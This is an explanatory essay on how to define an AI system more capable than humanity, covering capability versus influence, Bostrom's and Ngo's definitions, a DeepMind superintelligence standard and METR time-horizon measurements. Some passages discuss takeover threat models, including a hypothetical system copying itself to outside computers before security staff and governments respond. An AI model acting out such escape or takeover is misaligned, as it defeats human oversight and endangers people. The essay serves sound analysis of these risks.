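# When an AI system counts as more capable than humanity: defining the scale of influence

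## What it means for an AI system to be more capable than humanity

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a system "more capable than humanity" is a hypothetical machine that could outperform people at most of what they do, by enough that they might no longer be able to control it. The phrase has no settled definition, and "superintelligence", the best-known related term, has several. Writers disagree about whether such a machine must surpass the most intelligent individual or humanity as a whole, and they often don't say how much it would have to change the world to qualify.

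The phrase "more capable than humanity" is confusing partly because it conflates capability with influence. *Capability* is what a system can do when given a task and the means to attempt it. *Influence* is the difference its actions make in the world. The two often rise together, because people give more work to a system that does it well, but a system can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

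### A chess champion and a market crash

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and chess programs have kept improving since. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* reports that in November 2020 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, a top grandmaster, while playing two pawns down. The essay also gives a blocked position that people can easily see is a draw but that Stockfish, another leading program, scores as a clear win. Human players still lose to these programs despite such errors.

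Several experts in the late 1950s thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human thought. Bostrom (2014) explains in *Superintelligence* that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough, although it had seemed reasonable to suppose that grandmaster play required general intelligence, with abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind. A program built that way can play chess and do nothing else. Chess programs changed how professionals prepare and introduced a new kind of cheating at tournaments, but they changed very little outside chess.

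The same book describes a case of the opposite kind, the "Flash Crash" in American markets on 6 May 2010. A mutual fund group used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts on a share index. The program was designed to sell faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant the market could easily absorb the contracts. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster and prices fell further. At the bottom, the market had lost a trillion dollars in value, and some shares had traded at one cent or at 100,000 dollars. Bostrom remarks that the programs were not particularly intelligent or sophisticated. They had such a large effect because they were so widely used. By his account, high-frequency programs handled more than half of the shares traded on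 US markets.

A less dramatic example is the software that approves or declines card payments around the world. A bank clerk with the customer's file and a free hour might well judge any single payment better, but no bank employs enough clerks to review every payment this way, so the software decides.

### Four questions for a definition

Calling a system "more capable than humanity" requires settling four things: whom the system is compared with, in how many domains it must be better, how large its effects must be, and whether people could stop or reverse those effects. To see why each matters, suppose that a city of two million people lets a program run all its traffic lights.

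Whether the program counts as more capable than humans depends first on the *comparison class*, meaning the humans it is measured against and the tools and time they have. The program outperforms any single engineer, because no one person can retime a thousand junctions every few seconds. The city's traffic department, with its own software and a week to plan, might do just as well on an ordinary day and fall behind only when a burst water main closes a main road. Against all the engineers on Earth, with a year to work and any tools they liked, the program would probably lose, since they could write a better one.

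*Breadth* is the range of domains in which a system exceeds its comparison class. The traffic program can time lights, but it cannot build a tram line or persuade the council to fund one, so it would not meet a definition that requires superiority in nearly every field. A definition that requires superiority in only one field would include both the program and a pocket calculator.

The size of a system's effect also depends on how widely it is deployed. If a traffic-light program shortens the average journey in one city by two minutes, residents may be pleased, but nobody elsewhere will notice. If every large city in the world installed the same program, one faulty update could turn all the lights red on the same morning, stopping ambulances and food lorries on every continent. Apart from the fault, the code would be the same as when it served one city.

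Whether people can stop or reverse the effect depends on what backups they have kept. In the program's first month, the staff can set the lights to flashing amber and send police officers to the junctions. Fifteen years later, the city may have dismissed the staff and removed the manual controls, and the hospitals may have planned their ambulance stations around the program's timings. The council could still cut the power, but it may never do so because people might die. A definition therefore has to specify whether people count as able to stop an effect when the harm from stopping it might keep them from ever doing so.

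Past cases show the value of being able to stop an automated system or limit its effects. In the Flash Crash, an automatic circuit breaker halted trading in the futures at 2:45 in the afternoon, thirteen minutes after the selling program had started. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices soon began to recover most of what they had lost. That evening the exchanges and their regulators cancelled every trade made at a price at least 60 per cent away from its pre-crash level. The episode was enormous, but its remaining effects a week later were much smaller. The same thing happened on a tiny scale to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to win the US championship in a naval war game in 1981 and 1982, when a rule change blocked its strategies.

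Comparison class and breadth belong to capability, while size and reversibility belong to influence. The best-known definitions deal with capability alone.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's superintelligence

The worry that machines will take control is older than the definitions. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing gave no threshold at which this would happen.

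In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a now-famous argument, Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

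Good expected immense effects, but his definition doesn't include them. They are predictions about what would follow once a machine met the definition, and they depend on further assumptions. One is that better designs soon become better machines, which requires factories and people willing to build the machines.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison assumes that greater intelligence alone would be enough to escape human control. Humans dominate rabbits with fences, guns and farms as well as intelligence, but Good defines the machine only by its intelligence.

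The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times, with small changes. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields in which such an intellect would excel. He gave a second version in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to a magazine's annual question. The definition in his 2014 book also appears in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an article he wrote with Vincent Müller, where they call it tentative.

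| Definition | Compared with | Over what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any man, however clever | all intellectual activities | far surpasses |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2009 | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain | vastly outperforms |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly exceeds |

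The definition requires superior performance in many domains because computers would otherwise already qualify. As Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture critical of Bostrom, they have long outperformed people at narrow tasks from arithmetic to chess.

No row of the table gives an amount of influence. "Much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" describe margins of performance, and even social skill, the item on the 1998 list closest to power over other people, is still a skill. Bostrom also wrote in the 1998 paper that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Yet science and large companies have changed the world far more than most individuals ever will,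 so a definition that excludes them on these grounds does not measure influence, and Bostrom did not claim that it did.

### Why the amount matters

One could argue that a separate measure of influence is unnecessary, because enough intelligence brings influence with it. Bostrom's 2009 answer supports this view. He argued that humanity owes its position on Earth to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are unremarkable. A machine with much better brains would by definition be better at inventing, and it would also excel at planning, persuading and manipulating. It could quickly develop many technologies, including weapons.

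His own later figures complicate the argument. In the 2014 book he estimates that around 5000 BC humanity needed two centuries to expand its productive capacity enough to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. The world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes, more than a million times as fast. The individual human brain has hardly changed in those seven thousand years, unlike the number of people, their tools, their accumulated knowledge and the institutions through which they work together. Those changes required intelligence, but the same intelligence went with very different amounts of influence depending on the resources available. A machine might acquire such resources much faster than people did, but that claim about speed and access needs its own evidence.

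Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, each raise a practical objection. In slides for a talk, Narayanan responds to the finding that AI can pass the bar exam by pointing out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. This is a good objection to test scores but a weaker one to Bostrom's definition, since a machine that excelled in practically every field would also excel at the lawyer's actual job. In an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor makes the broader objection that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world. For example, a program with better legal judgement than any judge would decide no cases until a court gave it some. A court might do so because of the program's good judgement. Kapoor's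 objection therefore shows that a very capable system's power would depend on decisions that a definition of intelligence leaves out, but not that such a system would stay powerless.

For many purposes, such as choosing software for a company, it is enough to know how well a system performs. Arguments about loss of human control need more, because they claim that a machine would pursue something and that people would try to stop it and fail. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the central argument of the 2014 book, sets out the premises separately. One is that a system's intelligence does little to determine its goals. Another, labelled "Superpower", is that an early superintelligence would be clever enough and well enough equipped to take over whatever it could use on Earth, people included. Without the Superpower premise, the argument describes a very clever machine with possibly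 unwelcome goals, which people might still switch off. The premise depends heavily on the system having physical means, which the definition of superintelligence does not include.

Humanity could also lose control of a system that does not score highly. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that the action is over before people have the data to intervene. Wiener's example was a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does this harm without being clever, so Critch and Krueger define "prepotent" AI by its impact on the Earth and by humanity's inability to stop it, rather than starting from superintelligence.

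Some writers have used a standard of intelligence that fits the control argument better. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". This is the right comparison, since such a machine would have to overcome humanity as a whole. But the standard still describes capability rather than influence. A machine could meet it while running on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads, and so have no effect on the outside world.

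## One person, a team or all of humanity as the standard

Humanity as a whole is a hard standard to apply because people have never all worked together on anything. To compare a machine with humanity, we have to specify how many people are working, for how long and with what tools. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and a group at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind have each proposed figures. Measured in years of human work, their standards for superintelligence differ by a factor of about 27,000, but this measure is a poor guide to which standard is harder to meet.

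### Experts against the clock

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) argued that a yes-or-no threshold becomes less useful as systems get closer to it, and proposed a scale based on time. A system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t* to do each task.

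In Ngo's view, a 1-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in a picture or answering trivia questions on the spot. A 1-hour AGI would beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in office jobs, a 1-day AGI at negotiating business deals, and a 1-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system. A 1-year AGI would beat them at basically everything. He judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

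The time limit applies only to the humans, so the system may take a second or a week over a task for which the expert gets an hour. Ngo also leaves open how many copies of the system run, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. He chose experts as the standard because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating them means little. Few people, for instance, play chess well.

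Ngo bases the scale on time because he thinks it is very hard to stay coherent over a long task. People struggle with this, and language models struggle more, because the longer they work, the further they get from anything in their training data.

Some readers doubted that the time a task takes captures its difficulty. One, who had helped design a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser), described spending a month or two working out how to think about the device. After that, the designer could answer questions about it in a second, using concepts that appeared nowhere on the internet. Ngo replied that the research is a one-month task, so under his framework it should already require a 1-month AGI. He added that it is unfair to test a system on the exact questions one expert has been studying.

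That answer is reasonable for a single project but works less well for a whole career. As another reader pointed out, becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes much more than a year. If learning a profession counts as a task, a 1-year AGI does not cover every task. If it doesn't count, a system could qualify without being able to learn any profession that did not exist when it was trained.

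All of these comparisons are with one expert at a time. To describe more capable systems, Ngo added a second number. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. The traffic-light program from the previous section is far too narrow to be an AGI, but it illustrates the two numbers, since it beats one person who has a few seconds and loses to all the engineers on Earth working together for a year. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform everyone alive working together for a year.

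He does not say in his definition what tools the 8 billion people have. Presumably they have whatever exists at the time, including other AI systems, so the standard rises whenever technology improves.

### Ten years with the technology of 2010

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind, tries to hold the standard constant. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The report compares ASI with groups because one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which would make it hard to say whether to compare it with one person or with many.

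Under this definition, an ASI would, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. Such a group is comparable in size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI would also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more, so it would do the group's decade of work in a year or less.

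They don't intend these numbers to be exact, and in the summary at the end of their report they refer only to thousands of experts working for years. They treat intelligence as a continuum based on a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. For their purposes, it is enough that AGI and ASI are far apart on that continuum.

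The definition specifies a date because people can do more as their tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, and no system could exceed humans who were allowed to do that. According to the paper, the group in its definition, starting from the technology of 2010, would not have enough people or time to do this.

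A fixed date is useful for comparing systems over the years, since a system that passed in 2030 would still pass in 2040. It is less useful for judging whether people could keep control of a system, because they would use all the tools they had by then, and a group restricted to 2010 software would be a much weaker opponent. Ngo's moving standard is more realistic for that purpose, though nobody can predict where it will be.

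By a "collective", Genewein and colleagues mean the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, with members drawn from the entire human population. The standard is the best performance among all the groups that people could form, including groups of one, rather than the sum of what each person could do alone. For writing a novel, it may be set by one outstanding novelist, because a committee of thirty thousand would probably write a worse novel than its best member. Making more people available can't lower the standard, because a group can always leave some of them idle. A system therefore can't qualify just by beating a crowd whose members get in each other's way.

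The resulting opponent is idealised, because real companies and research fields rarely have the ideal size and their members do not all cooperate well. A system could fall short of this standard and still outperform every existing organisation.

The paper also considers a definition it calls "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. For a system that designs medicines, for example, the test would be whether ten thousand chemists could improve its designs. This could be a much higher bar, because people might still add something useful long after the system had overtaken any group working without it. The paper rejects the definition partly because its name could mislead. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still have to use the system to get results that people find useful and worthwhile.

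### Why person-years mislead

A person-year is the work one person does in a year. If "tens of thousands" of experts means 30,000, the DeepMind group does 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 person-years of work in ten years. Ngo's 8 billion people do 8 billion person-years in one year, about 27,000 times as many.

| Standard | People | Time | Person-years | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year AGI | 1 expert | 1 year | 1 | not stated |
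| ASI, as defined in 2026 | about 30,000 experts | 10 years | 300,000 | those of 2010 |
| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | everyone alive | 1 year | 8 billion | not stated |

By this arithmetic, all of humanity could do the experts' ten years of work in about twenty minutes, which is impossible, mainly because many tasks cannot be divided among everyone available. Twice as many people can search a pile of satellite photographs in about half the time. But a chemist cannot test a compound until someone has made it, and a five-year study of patients takes five years however many doctors join.

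If a project has S years of steps that must follow one another and W person-years of work that people can share out, a group of n people needs S + W/n years to finish it. Suppose S is four years and W is 180,000 person-years. The 30,000 experts would finish in 4 + 6 = 10 years. Eight billion people would need four years and about twelve minutes, so they would have no finished result after one year. A system could therefore outperform everyone alive over one year on this project and still fall short of what 30,000 experts would achieve in ten.

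Ngo's partial answer is that when a project takes people much longer than a year, as the proof of Fermat's last theorem did, they can almost always break it into subtasks that do not require the full context. If he is right, S is small for nearly every project. The claim is easier to believe of a finished proof, which readers can divide into steps, than of one that nobody has found. Until someone finds the proof, nobody knows which steps to hand out, and working that out may be the slowest part.

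Steps that must happen in order also limit machines. Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for experimental results. If the four years in the example are a trial in patients, even a perfect system could not finish the project in one year unless it found a way to avoid the trial. The tenfold speed-up therefore makes most sense for tasks that are mainly thinking.

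The formula also leaves out the difficulty of coordination. Among 30,000 people there are about 450 million pairs who might need to talk, and among 8 billion there are about 32 billion billion. Organisations reduce the number of conversations needed by adding layers of management, which bring delays and misunderstandings. Eight billion people have no common language, many of them are children, and some of the adults would have to keep growing food. One reader told Ngo that having so many people collaborate on a task for a year would be impractical, and asked how anyone should measure it.

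The answer depends on what "working together" means. Perfect cooperation would set an extremely high standard, and nobody knows what humanity could do under it because it has never happened. The standard may be much lower if the phrase means everyone starting to try to cooperate now, since they could spend most of the year deciding who was in charge. The DeepMind definition has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale, but it specifies good coordination, and people have at least seen companies and research fields of that size.

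Counting copies of a machine is just as unreliable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continue for another decade, the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, will grow ten-billion-fold. Where one copy of a system can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people on Earth. This does not make the system a match for 8 billion people. Copies could exchange information far faster than humans do, which should make them easier to coordinate. But human groups also benefit from members who know and think about different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much near-identical copies would gain from working together.

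### Humanity in full, or the part that can act together

People who write online about AI risk have had a similar argument over the term "overwhelming superintelligence". Its supporters use it for a system far more capable than humanity as a whole. They wanted a new term because people had begun to call systems superintelligent for being very good at some programming tasks. Critics asked why anyone should give up the old word, since Bostrom's definition already excludes systems that excel in only one domain.

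The supporters' best reply is that the old word covers both a system more capable than any one human and one more capable than all humans combined. They think people could quite possibly build the weaker kind without everyone dying. They expect the stronger kind to cause a catastrophe unless its builders get its goals almost exactly right. They also worry that systems in between could make themselves much stronger before anyone noticed.

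A system may not need to exceed humanity to defeat it. People might use only a fraction of their combined power against the system, so it could win while being much less capable than all of humanity. Conquerors have taken over large parts of the world without being more intelligent than everyone they conquered, and often they were cleverer than the people around them only in limited ways. Their opponents could usually have stopped them by acting together, but did not.

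Ngo's notation is useful here because it can describe the people who would actually be involved. Suppose a system running inside a company starts copying itself to outside computers on a Sunday night. At first it faces perhaps forty security staff with a few hours to act. Governments might join in by Wednesday, if they hear about it and agree on what is happening. The system could beat the security staff on Sunday night without being a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, and that may be enough, depending on what it can do by Wednesday.

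Supporters of the term accept that whether a system is overwhelming depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. They see this as an advantage because people can then avoid disaster either by not building such systems or by making society harder to overwhelm. Critics answer that "overwhelming" should not then describe the intelligence, because the same system might overwhelm a careless world and fail against a careful one. For planning, they want to distinguish a system that no safeguards could hold from one that could take over only because safeguards are weak. The critics are right, at least about definitions. Better safeguards would help against the second kind of system, but the only protection against the first is not to build it.

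One participant in the argument also pointed out that it is hard to say what counts as one system. A thousand copies that cannot communicate are separate opponents, and perhaps none of them is dangerous. If they can coordinate, it makes more sense to count them together. The most cautious comparison would be between all the machine intelligence in the world and only as much human intelligence as people can coordinate. By that standard, machines could overtake humanity by being better organised, even if no copy were more capable than a good human expert.

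### Measuring t and n

Researchers have put much more work into measuring t than n. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mainly software tasks, has AI models try the same tasks, fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

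*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. In January METR (2026) extended the set to 228 tasks, but it had timed humans on only five of the 31 long ones. In May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that estimates above that were unreliable.

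METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, says that tasks that would take a person about a working week are now within reach of the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the update's full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The 16 hours from May is therefore the safer number, though only as a lower bound.

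If the newer figures are right and the trend continues, horizons would reach a working year in about twenty months, since a year is five to six doublings longer than a week. But some doublings may be much harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

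A system with a one-week horizon also falls far short of a 1-week AGI. Ngo requires a system to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, while METR's horizon requires it to complete tasks, mostly in software, half the time. The DeepMind definition includes the word "reliably", which must mean much more than half the time. The models did badly on some tasks in the November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

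Results from everyday research work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on how the company uses coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), estimates that by October 2026 the agents succeeded on their own at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. These rates had at least roughly doubled since March, but they still imply a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, compared with METR's figure of a working week.

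In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from these figures and similar ones from Google that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He blames the need to score answers automatically, which favours tidy tasks over the messier ones common in real work, and this is probably part of the explanation. The gap between the two sets of figures shows how much t depends on the choice of tasks, even within computing. It does not measure the error in METR's figures, because the two sets come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time.

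None of these measurements compares a system with groups of different sizes. METR's human times are for one person working alone, so n is 1 throughout, and the OpenAI estimates do not compare agents with teams either. The closest thing to an estimate of n comes from a survey question in the OpenAI update. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. In a team of ten, the agents would be worth four colleagues. This is an opinion about how useful the agents are to the people who remain, and nobody tested it by reducing a team's size.

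Testing a system directly against the DeepMind group on a single task would take 300,000 person-years, which at 100,000 dollars each would cost 30 billion dollars. The experts would also have to avoid all technology newer than 2010 for a decade. It might be cheaper to train a system only on material written before 2010, choose a field in which tens of thousands of people worked over the next ten years, and see whether the system could match their results in one year. Researchers would have to keep every later discovery out of the training data, and the real field would be a lower standard than the ideally coordinated group in the definition. Genewein and colleagues describe measuring general intelligence beyond the human level with any finite set of tests as an unsolved problem.

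## How broad the superiority must be

A chess program that no group of people can beat meets a very hard standard, but only in one domain. Calling a system more capable than humanity requires deciding which other domains count, how well the system must do in each, and how to combine the results into a single verdict. The method of combining them can determine the verdict on its own.

### Three systems in five domains

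Suppose researchers score three systems in mathematics, medicine, engineering, persuasion and management, on a scale where 1 equals the best human team. System A scores 100 in mathematics and 0.2 in the other four domains. System B scores 1.5 in all five. System C scores 3 in every domain except management, where it scores 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no upper limit | 20.16 | 1.5 | 2.5 | A |
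| Average, no score counting for more than 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.9 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 1.5 | 2.10 | C |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Share of domains above 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% | B |

A's average is (100 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 20.16. A plain average ranks A as the most capable system by far, although people do much better than A at almost everything. Low scores reduce the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores) more than they reduce the plain average, so the geometric mean ranks C first.

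Limiting how much any one score can count also changes the winner. B has the highest average with a limit from 1 to 1.75, C with a limit between 1.75 and 11.7, and A with a limit above 11.7.

The plain average also depends on what the researchers measure. System A might score 100 if they count theorems, because it proves a hundred times as many a year as the best human team, but only 2 if they rate the difficulty of its hardest theorem. Counting the domains where A scores above 1 avoids this problem, because it only requires knowing which side did better, but it ignores the size of the lead.

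The right rule depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. If a system has to invent, test and manufacture a drug and run the company that sells it, all without help, the step it does worst limits the result. If C can hire human managers, its score of 0.5 matters much less.

### An average over every computable environment

The Legg-Hutter score, the loose basis for the continuum of intelligence in the DeepMind report, avoids choosing domains by including every task that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal idea of intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula:

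Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from the history of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so each environment brings its own goal with it.
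- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It can never exceed 1.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within that limit.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
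- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The best strategy with fair coins is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Few people would call this a domain of human activity, but it has a large weight because it is a simple environment.

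*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that an average over infinitely many environments cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weights reward agents that make the simpler guess, at least on average.

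The limit on reward stops one brilliant skill from dominating the score. However well an agent plays chess, the game can add no more than its own weight to the total. If the shortest program for the game and an opponent took 1,000 bits, that weight would be a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, below even a crude learning program that remembers which action has earned most after each observation, repeats it nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue can't learn even that much. It would have been useless if someone had changed the rules of chess, whereas Kasparov would still have been a strong player.

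Nobody can compute the score exactly, because doing so requires K(μ), the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the environment. Trying every candidate program does not work, because some run forever and no general method can tell in advance which ones will stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this limit, known as the halting problem. Researchers can still find an upper bound for K, since the shortest program can be no longer than any program that works. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests replacing K with Levin's Kt complexity, a related measure that also accounts for a program's running time. Even then, a practical test could only sample a finite number of environments.

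Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if superintelligence were defined by a list of benchmarks, someone could build a system that passed them all without being superintelligent.

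Two other objections matter more for comparing a machine with humanity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The score also depends on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter note that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and they expect that number to be small. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so 50 added bits divide it by about a quadrillion. Someone who wanted Deep Blue to do well could choose a reference computer on which chess has a one-bit program, giving chess a weight of one half.

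The formula also includes no human standard. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they don't know how people would do in complex ones and suggest some learning algorithms might compare well with humans. An agent could therefore outscore every person by solving millions of tiny puzzles and still be unable to run a hospital. The formula rewards breadth without letting one skill dominate, but a high score wouldn't establish that a system has overtaken humanity.

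### Levels for narrow and general systems

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) measures AI systems against human performance and rates breadth separately from skill. Its grid has six levels of performance and two columns, for narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
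| 0, No AI | no level given | calculator software | online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT and similar models of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none |
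| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. AlphaFold is at Level 5 because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Stockfish is also at Level 5, despite its errors in blocked positions. Neither is close to qualifying for the general column, whose bottom cell Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence. The 2026 DeepMind report sets a higher standard than that cell because it compares a system with large groups of experts.

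To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. Those tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but the definition does not require them.

The word "most" is imprecise. Morris and colleagues decline to specify which tasks belong on the list or what share a system must pass, although they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent. In the example, system B is superintelligent whether "most" means more than half or 90 per cent. System C, which beats the best human teams in four of five domains, is superintelligent only if "most" means more than half.

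One argument is that a system that passes most of a broad test, including new tasks that the testers keep adding, will eventually fail only at things too unusual to matter. This argument is reasonable for deciding whether to use the system but weaker for judging whether people could control it, because people trying to stop the system would look for those unusual failures.

The grid also has only two columns, so it cannot show small differences in breadth. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe Deep Blue and AlphaZero as narrow superintelligences but note that Deep Blue is narrower, since AlphaZero plays Go and shogi as well as chess. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticised the grid for treating generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels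 based on the number and variety of tasks that a system has mastered. These levels describe existing systems better, but a definition of superintelligence would still have to specify which level is enough.

### A margin in every family of tasks

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, replaces "most" with a number. The scale borrows its name from Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract, and runs from fixed office automation to superintelligence. Its test of breadth has four steps:

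1. Testers divide the tasks into families, or domains, and score the quality of each result from 0 to 1.
2. In each family, they subtract the average score of a team of human experts from the system's average score.
3. They divide the difference by its standard error, which measures how much it might vary by chance. If the result, called the margin, reaches a chosen threshold such as 2, they count the system as superhuman in that family.
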